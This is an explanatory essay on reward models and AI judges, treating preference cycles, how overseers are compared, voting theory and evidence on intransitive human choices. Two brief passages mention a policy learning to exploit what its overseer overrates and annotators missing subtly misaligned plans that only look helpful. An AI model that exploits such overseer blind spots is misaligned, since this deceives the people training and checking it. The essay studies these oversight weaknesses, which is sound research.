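# Cycles among reward models and AI judges, and how to choose an overseer

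## Reward models, judges and what it means for one to beat another

Reward models and AI judges stand in for human preferences when developers train or check other AI systems. A language model produces far more answers during training than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human opinions and build a system that predicts the rest. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score, meant to track how much people would like it. A judge is a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers or to grade a single one. A model's overseer is the reward model, judge or combination of them that a developer uses to train or check it. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

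*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than a hundred overseers. The natural way to choose among them is to compare candidates in pairs and keep the winner, but this works only if the results form a consistent ranking. Reward model A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. In such a cycle every candidate loses to some other candidate, so "the best one" has no obvious meaning. Whether cycles can happen depends on what counts as one overseer beating another, and researchers use at least four different tests.

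### From human choices to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better, which gives a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Some datasets take these labels from AI judges or automatic checks instead. The reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reads the prompt and the answer together, and a final layer that turns the network's last internal state into one number instead of a next word.

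To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5, B scores 0.5 and C scores −0.5. A leads B by 1 point, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A over B. B also leads C by 1 point, so its chance against C is 73% too. A leads C by 2 points, which gives 88%. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change these percentages, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A score of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

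Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 point and 1.31 if it trails by 1 point, and the correction to the network is larger in the second case.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things a reward model compresses into one score, along with the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used. The usual justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms acts as if maximizing a single quantity. One of the axioms rules out cycles. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the axioms hold for the data that reward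 models learn from, since people's preferences drift, depend on framing, and can form cycles when the options are complex.

### How a judge differs

A judge gives its verdict in text, so it needs no special final layer. The developer gives it plain-language instructions, the prompt and the answers, then reads the verdict from its reply. Many papers call such a model a "generative reward model", and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says the most common type is a language model acting as a judge. Developers can also train a judge further on human choices, often so that it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Scoring models cost less to run, as *RightDiff* (2026) notes, but their scores come with no explanation of why one answer is better.

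Judges also seem to be better than scoring models at comparing answers. Wang and colleagues trained one of each on the same human choices, starting from the same small Llama model. The judge did clearly better on two benchmarks of paired answers, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used the two to train a policy, because of how training uses an overseer.

### How an overseer steers a policy

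The simplest use of an overseer is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the overseer picks the best, and the user sees only that one. Malik and colleagues used an N of 16 in their tests.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the overseer scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the quantity to maximize, which in words is

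$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. The penalty helps the policy keep the abilities it had before. One popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so an answer gains probability only if it scores above the average.

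All of this requires a number for each answer, and a judge that compares pairs doesn't supply one. A common workaround uses as the score the probability that the judge will pick the new answer over a fixed reference answer. Wang and colleagues found that these probabilities often collapse once the judge reasons before answering, and that they partly measure the judge's confidence instead of the answer's quality. They instead run a small tournament among the sampled answers and use each answer's number of wins as its reward. Rewards built from rankings raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%.

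But counting wins can fail when the judge's preferences form a cycle. If the judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each answer has one win, so all three rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Wang and colleagues warn that such cycles can arise in practice, and add a step that discards the most weakly supported verdicts until a ranking remains.

### Transitivity, cycles and Condorcet's three voters

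A relation is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. A cycle breaks this rule. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case, but the example that matters most for overseers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied voting in eighteenth-century France. Take three voters, each of whom ranks the same three candidates:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
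|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | A | B | C |
| Middle choice | B | C | A |
| Bottom choice | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each voter's ranking is consistent, so the cycle comes only from adding up the votes.

A margin matrix records the same results as numbers. The entry in row i and column j is i's win rate against j minus j's win rate against i:

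| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| C | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, since one side's win is the other side's loss. Each row here also adds up to zero, so fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these votes would give A, B and C the same score. The formula would then predict an even split for every pair, although the actual votes split two to one in each.

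A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. The three-voter example has none. If we add a candidate D whom voters 1 and 2 rank first and voter 3 ranks last, D beats each of the others by two votes to one and is a Condorcet winner, even though A, B and C still form a cycle. So a cycle interferes with choosing a winner only when it involves the top candidates. In that case, one option is to pick at random with carefully chosen probabilities, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

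### Two places where a cycle can sit

It is easy to mix up cycles in preferences over answers with cycles among the overseers that rank those answers.

A reward model that scores each answer on its own can never have cyclic preferences over the answers to one prompt, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, treat this as a defect, arguing that human preferences often contain cycles. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives a plausible mechanism, which is that objects have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. For example, someone might choose between two answers on accuracy and between another two on tone. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) calls such cycles a recurring finding but acknowledges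 a debate about how common they are.

If the preferences form a cycle, a model that gives each answer a single score must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, however much data it sees. The same is true of a judge that grades answers one at a time, because a fixed set of grades can always be sorted. A judge that reads both answers together can get all three comparisons right, as can some specially built preference models. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents each answer by a list of numbers instead of a single score, and it learned cyclic preferences of a kind that Bradley-Terry reward models struggle to represent.

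Reward models can beat one another in a cycle even when each one ranks answers consistently. In Condorcet's table, A, B and C could stand for three reward models, and the three voters for three criteria, such as accuracy, safety and tone. A then beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Replacing these reward models with judges that can express cyclic preferences wouldn't necessarily help, because the cycle comes from how the contest combines the criteria.

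### Four meanings of "beats"

Most such contests need someone to say which answers are really better. The reference evaluator is the human panel or stronger model whose verdicts a study treats as correct; papers often call it the "gold" standard or the "oracle". "Reward model A beats reward model B" can then mean any of these:

1. A is more often right than B on a shared test set.
2. A is more often right than B on contested cases, the pairs of answers on which the two disagree.
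3. A is ahead of B on more criteria, or for more groups of people.
4. A trains a policy whose answers win more than half the time against answers from a policy trained with B.

The standard way to compare reward models and judges is by their accuracy on a shared test set. The benchmark that Malik and colleagues built has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in five of them the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The final score is the plain average over the domains, which hides differences between them. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in their results, 84.1, but it scored 77.6 on math, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 89.8.

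Contested cases can give very different results from a shared test. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched a large pool of answers for those on which each pair of ten reward models differed most in their scores. The Skywork model that led the shared test came last, agreeing with the reference evaluator in only 24.9% of its cases. Each model took part in just 90 cases, but chance alone would rarely put a model that far below one half. The reference evaluator was a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose preferences may explain part of the reversal. If both tests used one fixed set of answers, they would always produce the same winner between models A and B, because the cases on which A and B agree add equally to both models' totals. The results can differ here because each pair of models gets its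 own set of cases.

Counting the criteria or groups on which one reward model beats another makes sense when no single standard of "right" exists. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared a reward model for the quality of summaries with one for their faithfulness, and the two ranked a pair of answers the same way only 43.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Preferences also differ between people. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, fitted separate reward models to separate groups of annotators and found that these matched each group's choices better. Counting ignores the size of each lead, so a reward model can come out ahead by winning narrowly on two criteria even if it loses badly on the third.

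Developers ultimately care about the trained policy, and reward-model accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", predicts its quality unevenly. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the quality of best-of-16 answers. In reinforcement learning, however, decent and good reward models trained policies of about the same quality, and some top scorers barely helped when they came from a different base model than the policy did. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on this benchmark and the performance of the trained policies.

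Razin and colleagues proved one reason why a less accurate reward model can improve a policy faster than a more accurate one. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give nearly identical scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write. The training gradient is then close to zero, whereas a less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can provide a larger one. The spread depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the reward model that improves one policy faster may improve another more slowly.

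### Why the choice matters

A developer's choice of overseer matters because overseers often disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same answer, their scores had an average variance above 4. That figure probably overstates the disagreement, since two Bradley-Terry models' scores can differ by a constant and still rank every answer identically. But reward models trained on different people's choices also differ in their rankings. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) suggests that when one reward model guides a policy toward its more distinctive preferences, another reward model used to check the result shows a smaller gain.

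## When reward models can beat one another in cycles

Comparing reward models by accuracy on a shared test set can never produce a cycle, because each model gets its own number before the comparison starts. The other three ways of comparing them don't do this, so they can produce cycles. Trained policies can form a cycle even if a perfect reference evaluator places every answer on a single scale of quality. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (Demler and Demler, 2023), a paper about comparing medical treatments, cites a proof by Lumley and Gillen that only tests based on one number per group are guaranteed to avoid cycles.

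### Accuracy on a shared test set

Suppose that reward models A and B take the same test. For each case $k$, write $a_k = 1$ if A picks the right answer and $a_k = 0$ if it doesn't, and define $b_k$ in the same way for B. A wins the case if only A is right, which makes $a_k - b_k$ equal to 1. If only B is right the difference is −1, and if both are right or both are wrong it is 0. Adding up over the whole test gives

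$$\text{A's wins} - \text{B's wins} = \sum_k (a_k - b_k) = \text{A's correct answers} - \text{B's correct answers}$$

So A beats B exactly when A has more correct answers. If A beats B and B beats C, then A has more correct answers than C, so C can't beat A.

Suppose A is right on 80 of 100 test cases and B is right on 75. They might differ on only five cases, all of which A wins, or on 45, of which A wins 25 and B wins 20. A leads by five cases either way, but it wins 100% of the contested cases in the first situation and 56% in the second.

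The proof still works if some cases count for more than others, provided that every comparison between reward models uses the same weights, so an average over domains can't produce a cycle either. It also works for small tests, where an unlucky sample can put the reward models in the wrong order but not in a cycle.

When reward models are compared by how often they match a reference evaluator's preferences, they cannot form a cycle, even if the evaluator's preferences do. Suppose the evaluator prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1. A reward model that scores each answer on its own can match at most two of these preferences. But each reward model still has a total number of matches, and the models can always be ranked by that total.

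Voting theory has a more general version of this result. *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) restates Inada's 1969 theorem, which implies that majority rule gives a consistent ranking if every voter only sorts the options into two classes. Here the test cases correspond to the voters, and the two classes are "right" and "wrong". With a third class, a consistent ranking is no longer guaranteed. If each verdict were graded right, half right or wrong, one reward model would beat another by getting the higher grade on more cases. The grades on three cases could then produce the same rankings of three reward models as Condorcet's voters gave their candidates, and so the same cycle. Ranking the models by their total grades would avoid this.

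The guarantee also fails if different pairs are compared on different tests. This can happen by accident when a judge gives no readable verdict on some cases. If a developer compares each pair of judges only on the cases both answered, the test differs slightly from pair to pair.

### Contested cases chosen for each pair

Some evaluations deliberately use a different test for each pair of models. People's verdicts are expensive, and a verdict on a case where two models agree doesn't help show which is better. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) therefore searched a large pool for the prompts on which two language models' answers differed most, and asked people to judge only those. They repeated the search for every pair of models.

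For reward models the natural measure of disagreement is the gap between their score differences. If reward model A gives answers 1 and 2 the scores $s_A(1)$ and $s_A(2)$, the gap between A and B is

$$\big|\,[s_A(1) - s_A(2)] - [s_B(1) - s_B(2)]\,\big|$$

Luo and colleagues rescaled all the reward models' scores to a common range and, for each pair, kept the ten cases with the largest gap.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the data contain three kinds of case, X, Y and Z. The table gives each reward model's margin, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's. A positive margin means the model judged correctly.

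| Kind of case | Share of data | A's margin | B's margin | C's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | +1 | −1 | +0.05 |
| Y | 30% | +0.05 | +1 | −1 |
| Z | 20% | −1 | +0.05 | +1 |

A is right on X and Y, so its overall accuracy is 80%. B is right on Y and Z (50%), and C is right on X and Z (70%). On a shared test, A would beat C, and both would beat B.

Now test each pair only on the kind of case where their margins differ most:

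| Pair | Gap on X | Gap on Y | Gap on Z | Tested on | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | X | A |
| B and C | 1.05 | 2 | 0.95 | Y | B |
| C and A | 0.95 | 1.05 | 2 | Z | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each winner is right on every case in its test. Two of the three results contradict overall accuracy, since C is 20 points more accurate than B and A is 10 points more accurate than C. The calculation doesn't use the shares of the data, so C would still beat A even if Z were one case in a million. Bradley-Terry scores would hide the cycle, as they did with Condorcet's voters.

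The cycle disappears if each pair is tested on all the cases where their verdicts differ, in their natural proportions. B and C differ on X, where C is right, and on Y, where B is right. X is more common, so C now beats B by 50 to 30. A beats C by 30 to 20 and B by 50 to 20, so the results now rank all three by accuracy.

Making the tests more varied only partly fixes the problem. Feng and colleagues worried that their search would keep finding the same type of failure, so they penalized prompts that resembled earlier choices. If such a penalty led to equal numbers of X, Y and Z in every test here, each reward model would be right two-thirds of the time and all three would tie. That would remove the cycle, but it would also hide the real differences in accuracy, which depend on how common each kind of case is.

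The contested results may still be worth taking seriously, because they can reveal a model's failures. Feng and colleagues describe their approach as comparing models by trying to falsify them, so that the better model is the one for which counterexamples are harder to find. In the cycle above, A is confidently wrong on Z, which its 80% accuracy doesn't reveal. This failure may matter more than the share of Z in today's data suggests, because a policy learns to write whatever its overseer overrates, and rare failures can become common once training begins. That is a good reason to look for contested cases, but it doesn't make C a better overseer than A, because C also fails on Y.

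Separate tests can also produce cycles by chance. If three reward models are equally good and each pair gets its own random sample, each result is a coin flip. Two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 25% if we ignore ties. Ten equally good reward models form 120 groups of three, and about 30 of those would be cyclic on average. Testing each pair on more cases of the same kind would show whether chance caused a cycle, but the developer has to retest the reward models on a shared set to find out whether the choice of cases caused it.

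### Winning on more criteria

A shared test set doesn't prevent cycles if the winner is whichever reward model is ahead on more criteria. Here are three reward models with their accuracy, in percent, on cases about facts, safety and tone:

| | Facts | Safety | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 90 | 80 |

A beats C on facts and safety, C beats B on facts and tone, and B beats A on safety and tone. Each winner leads by 10 points on two criteria and trails by 20 on the third, so all three have the same average. The cycle can also occur when the averages differ. Raising A's accuracy on facts from 90 to 99 lifts its average to 83 but changes none of the three results, so A still loses to B.

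*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) formally defines this kind of contest. Model A is at least as good as model B overall if it does at least as well as B on at least half the tasks. The paper contrasts this rule with the mean win rate, which scores each model against the others on each task and then averages over the tasks. The mean win rate gives each model a single number, so it can't produce a cycle. In the example, all three reward models get 50%.

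Counting how many criteria favor one model over another is appealing when the criteria have no common scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treated 39 language tasks as voters because their metrics were not comparable across tasks. Of the 37 language models compared, code-davinci-002 beat every other model head to head.

How often a winner exists depends on how much the criteria have in common. In *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018) summarize the standard calculation, in which a very large number of voters rank the candidates at random. A Condorcet winner exists 91.2% of the time with three candidates, 51.1% with ten and 25.5% with 27. They also proved that when every pair of candidates is close to a tie, the chance drops to 75% for three candidates and about 2% for ten.

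A reward model built on a stronger language model will probably do better on most criteria, so real criteria should agree more often than random voters would, which makes a Condorcet winner more likely. But developers usually have to choose between reward models of similar quality, where cycles are most common. Cycles should therefore be rare between strong and weak reward models and more frequent among the best few.

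*Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies a condition that rules out such cycles in majority comparisons. The condition holds if the models can be arranged in a line, for example from most cautious to most permissive, so that each criterion has a best point on the line and models do worse the further they are from it on either side. With three models, this means that one of them never comes last on any criterion. The example above violates the condition, since B comes last on facts, C on safety and A on tone.

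### Policies that beat one another

Cycles among trained policies are more surprising, because they can arise with one criterion, one set of prompts and no errors by the reference evaluator. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, adapt an example from a classic puzzle about dice. Suppose that each answer has a true quality from 1 to 9, and the reference evaluator always prefers the answer with the higher quality. Reward models A, B and C have each trained a policy, and each policy writes answers of three different qualities, equally often:

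| Policy trained with | Qualities of its answers | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

There are nine equally likely pairings between A's policy and B's. A's policy wins five of them, because the 9 beats all three of B's answers, while the 4 and the 2 each beat only the 1. B's policy wins five of its nine pairings with C's, because the 8 beats all three of C's answers and the 6 beats the 5 and the 3. C's policy wins five of its nine pairings with A's, because the 7 and the 5 each beat the 4 and the 2, and the 3 beats the 2. Each policy therefore beats the next with probability 5/9, or about 56%.

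The preferences over answers are consistent here. The cycle arises because a win rate measures only which answer is better, not by how much. Improving A's best answer from 9 to 12 would raise the mean quality of A's policy to 6, the highest of the three, but the policy would still lose to C's.

The cycle can remain even when the verdicts are noisy. If the nine qualities are Bradley-Terry scores, so that the better answer usually wins, the three win rates become 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%. The Bradley-Terry model can therefore hold exactly for answers and still fail for the policies that write them.

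Win rate and mean quality can also rank policies differently when there are only two. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares a safe option that always has quality 0 with a risky one that has quality 1 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise. The risky option wins 90% of the comparisons, although its mean quality is −1.1. A developer who chose overseers by win rate would prefer the overseer whose policy gives a terrible answer one time in ten. In Yu's simulations of this choice, the version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation ended up with the risky option in all 20 runs.

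Munos and colleagues give a much milder example in which the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Three answers have scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. One policy always writes the middle answer, and another writes the worst answer two-thirds of the time and the best answer one-third of the time. The second policy has the higher mean score, 0.73 against 0.69, but it loses 50.5% of comparisons with the first.

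Demler and Demler collect several conditions under which win rates can't cycle. One is that quality takes only two values, as it does for math problems with a checkable answer. Another is that every policy's quality has a symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution. A third is that all the distributions have the same shape and differ only by a constant shift. Open-ended writing probably doesn't meet these conditions, since a policy that usually writes well and occasionally fails badly has a lopsided distribution.

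Lopsided distributions don't guarantee a cycle, however. Hazła and colleagues studied dice with very many sides and random numbers on them. If the numbers come from a uniform distribution and all the dice have the same mean, the chance that three dice form a cycle approaches 25%. For a wide range of other distributions, it approaches zero, even though the means are still equal. With so many sides, the winner depends almost entirely on the average percentile of the numbers on each die, so the dice can be ranked by that one number. In the uniform case, however, dice with equal means also have equal average percentiles, so small details decide the winner. It is less clear how far this result extends to policies, because the theorem is about dice whose numbers all come from the same distribution, and different reward models may train policies with systematically different distributions.

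There is also a limit to how strong these cycles can be. Demler and Demler report that when three policies answer one prompt independently, at least one of the win rates must be 61.8% or lower. The limit is slightly higher over many prompts, because some prompts may suit one policy and some another. If the reference evaluator is consistent, then for any three answers at most two of the statements "A's answer beats B's", "B's answer beats C's" and "C's answer beats A's" can be true, so the three win rates add up to at most 200% and the lowest is at most 66.7%.

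This gives a rough way to trace a cycle's source. If all three win rates are clearly above 66.7% on the same prompts, the reference evaluator's own preferences must be cyclic. The win rates in the contested-case example total 300%, which a consistent reference evaluator can produce only if the pairs have separate tests.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that cycles in win rates can be very weak in practice. Demler and Demler compared how long patients survived in the four treatment groups of a clinical trial with more than 25,000 patients. The results formed cycles, but every win rate was below 51%, so the cycles could easily be due to chance. Comparisons of the time to a first heart attack had win rates of up to 59% and formed no cycle.

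### Which cycles remain when the test or the measure changes

Changing the measure can remove a cycle without settling which policy is best. One option is to measure every policy against the same opponent, which gives each policy one number. *Success-Odds* (2020) does this for another set of cyclic dice by comparing each die with a mixture of all three, and the dice come out exactly equal. The policies in the table above would tie in the same way. With other opponents they don't:

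| Opponent always writes answers of quality | A's policy wins | B's policy wins | C's policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 8.5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

C's policy ranks first against a weak opponent, B's against a middling one, and A's against a strong one. Each row is a consistent ranking, but a developer who saw only one row couldn't tell that the winner depended on the choice of opponent.

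Mean quality doesn't depend on an opponent, but it depends on the scale. If we replace each quality by its square root, C's policy has the highest mean, and if we replace each by its cube, A's does. The win rates stay the same in both cases. Yu proves that, similarly, stretching the scale of the outcomes doesn't affect training on comparisons as long as their order stays the same. Win rates therefore have an advantage when nobody can say how much better one answer is than another. People who only pick winners don't supply that information directly. A Bradley-Terry fit infers distances between answers from how often people disagree, but people may agree completely about a difference that hardly matters.

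So the dice cycle disappears if the developer has a scale of quality on which averages are meaningful. Such a scale is easiest to defend when its numbers measure something concrete, such as the cost of a mistake.

Averaging the criteria has a similar weakness. In the example with facts, safety and tone, suppose one criterion gets a weight of 40% and the other two get 30% each. Reward model A wins if facts get the extra weight, B if safety does, and C if tone does. If the developer knows how much each criterion matters, the cycle was only a side effect of counting criteria. If the criteria stand for groups of people with different preferences, there may be no agreed weights, and a developer who averages anyway settles the conflict by assumption.

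One kind of cycle persists regardless of the prompts or sample size. Suppose the reference evaluator itself prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1 on every prompt. Three policies that each write one of these answers will then beat one another in a cycle. No single scale of quality can reproduce these preferences, so there is no true mean quality by which to compare the policies. If human preferences contain cycles like this, a developer first has to decide what would be a better specification of those preferences.

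## What a better specification of human preferences can mean

Developers train reward models on records of what people chose, but a reward model shouldn't always match those choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to read the records. On the usual reading, all annotators report on the same underlying quality and their disagreements are noise, so a better reward model comes closer to that quality, and a cycle is a mistake. On the other reading, annotators disagree because they want different things. The reward model is then a compromise between them, and a cycle may accurately reflect their preferences. Which reading fits depends on where the cycle came from.

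### Groups whose members disagree

Condorcet's three voters produced a cycle although each of them was consistent. A cleverer voting rule can't fully solve this problem, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and he asked for three things:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
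- No single person's ranking always prevails.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, whatever they think of C.

No rule can satisfy all three. Majority votes on each pair do satisfy them, but they don't always give a ranking.

Bradley-Terry training does not satisfy the third condition. Halpern and colleagues restate a proof that, with unlimited data and if each answer can be given any score, this training ranks answers by how often each one beats a random answer from the pool of candidates. Voting theorists call this the Borda count. It always produces a ranking, but the order of A and B depends on which other answers are in the pool, and B can rank above A even when most people prefer A.

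In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) defined a reward as capturing a group's preferences if, in every pair of answers, it gives the higher score to the one that more than half the people prefer. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter. Assuming no exact ties, they proved that such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

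If preferences contain a cycle, no reward can match them, because scores can't form a cycle. If there is no cycle, one answer must beat all the others. That answer gets the highest score, and repeating the process with the remaining answers ranks them all. Checking groups of three is enough, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then either C beats A, which makes a cycle of A, B and C, or A beats C, which makes a cycle of A, C and D.

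Liu and colleagues also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. In the simplest version, three or more people each rank $n$ answers independently and completely at random. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The bound also holds, with different constants, when some answers are more popular than others. In that version each answer has a weight, and each person fills in a ranking from the top, picking among the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe this as a result about a growing number of annotators, but it is the number of answers that grows.

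The theorem is weaker evidence against reward models than it first appears. The weights have fixed limits, so a long list must contain many answers of nearly equal appeal, and a single cycle among mediocre answers counts as a failure. Also, the cycles in the weighted version arise because the panel is small. The chance that a new person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log w$ as the score. The wider population therefore has no cycle, and a reward model of that population should not reproduce the panel's cycles.

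Other populations have cycles, and asking more people wouldn't remove them. Three answers have six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among those rankings give a cycle.

### One person with several criteria

A single person's choices can also form a cycle. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations no utility scale reflects individuals' preferences even approximately. Such a cycle may arise as in Condorcet's paradox, with the person's criteria in place of the voters.

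Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described another. An employer cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore ignores IQ differences of up to 3 points and decides those cases on experience. Take these three applicants:

| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

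X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, but Z beats X on intelligence. Someone comparing a chatbot's answers could create the same kind of cycle by judging some pairs on accuracy and others on style.

Tversky tested for this pattern with five gambles. Gamble *a* paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and raised the chance of winning by 1/24, up to gamble *e*, which paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the chances only as the black part of a disc, so small differences were easy to overlook. From 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky picked eight who had shown signs of the pattern, and over five weeks they chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and for five of them the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. Participant 1 chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b*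 over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but also chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether such choices show cyclic preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearest to her classroom, which changes with the day of the week. Her preferences form a ranking on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

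The 200% limit on the three win rates around a cycle also applies to a person whose choices come from a mixture of rankings like this. Regenwetter and colleagues looked for violations of this limit in Tversky's data and in more than 20 other studies, and found them only about as often as chance would produce. For example, participant 1 chose a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and e over a 85%, a total of 215%. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that total is about 16 points, so the excess could easily be chance.

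Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many participants violated transitivity in predictable ways, but *Risky decision making* lists recent attempts that failed to reproduce his pattern. Even a successful replication wouldn't refute Regenwetter and colleagues, because the adviser's majority choices are cyclic too. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, examines their assumption that people draw a fresh ranking at every choice. An alternative is that people have steadier preferences and sometimes make errors. So apparent cycles in one person's choices are easy to produce, but there is little firm evidence that people have stable cyclic preferences.

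A developer usually can't tell whether a cycle comes from one person or from a group. To find a cycle within one person, the developer needs at least three comparisons from that person, and needs to repeat them under the same conditions to rule out a mixture like the adviser's. Halpern and colleagues point out that with only one comparison per annotator, a developer can't even distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population.

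### Differences that people fail to notice

Cycles can also appear when everyone agrees about what makes an answer good but can't always see it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models an annotator's choice by its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of picking an answer divided by the probability of not picking it:

$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

Here Δ is how much better the answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention that difference gets, and η is a default bias toward one of the answers, perhaps because it is longer or comes first.

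A nearly even split can therefore mean either that the two answers are close (Δ is small) or that the difference between them is large but hidden (Δ is large but β is small). With no default pull, a difference of 0.2 with attention of 1 gives a 55% chance of picking the better answer, and so does a difference of 4 with attention of 0.05. Bradley-Terry training treats both pairs as near-ties. Xing thinks this is most dangerous for subtle misalignment, such as a plan that looks helpful but creates risks later.

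Collecting more labels is a poor remedy. Suppose an annotator knows that two answers differ by 1 but not which is better. By Xing's bound, identifying the better one with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels if attention is 1, and at least 325 if it is 0.1. If the default pull is unknown, no number of labels is enough, because the data determine only the sum of η and βΔ.

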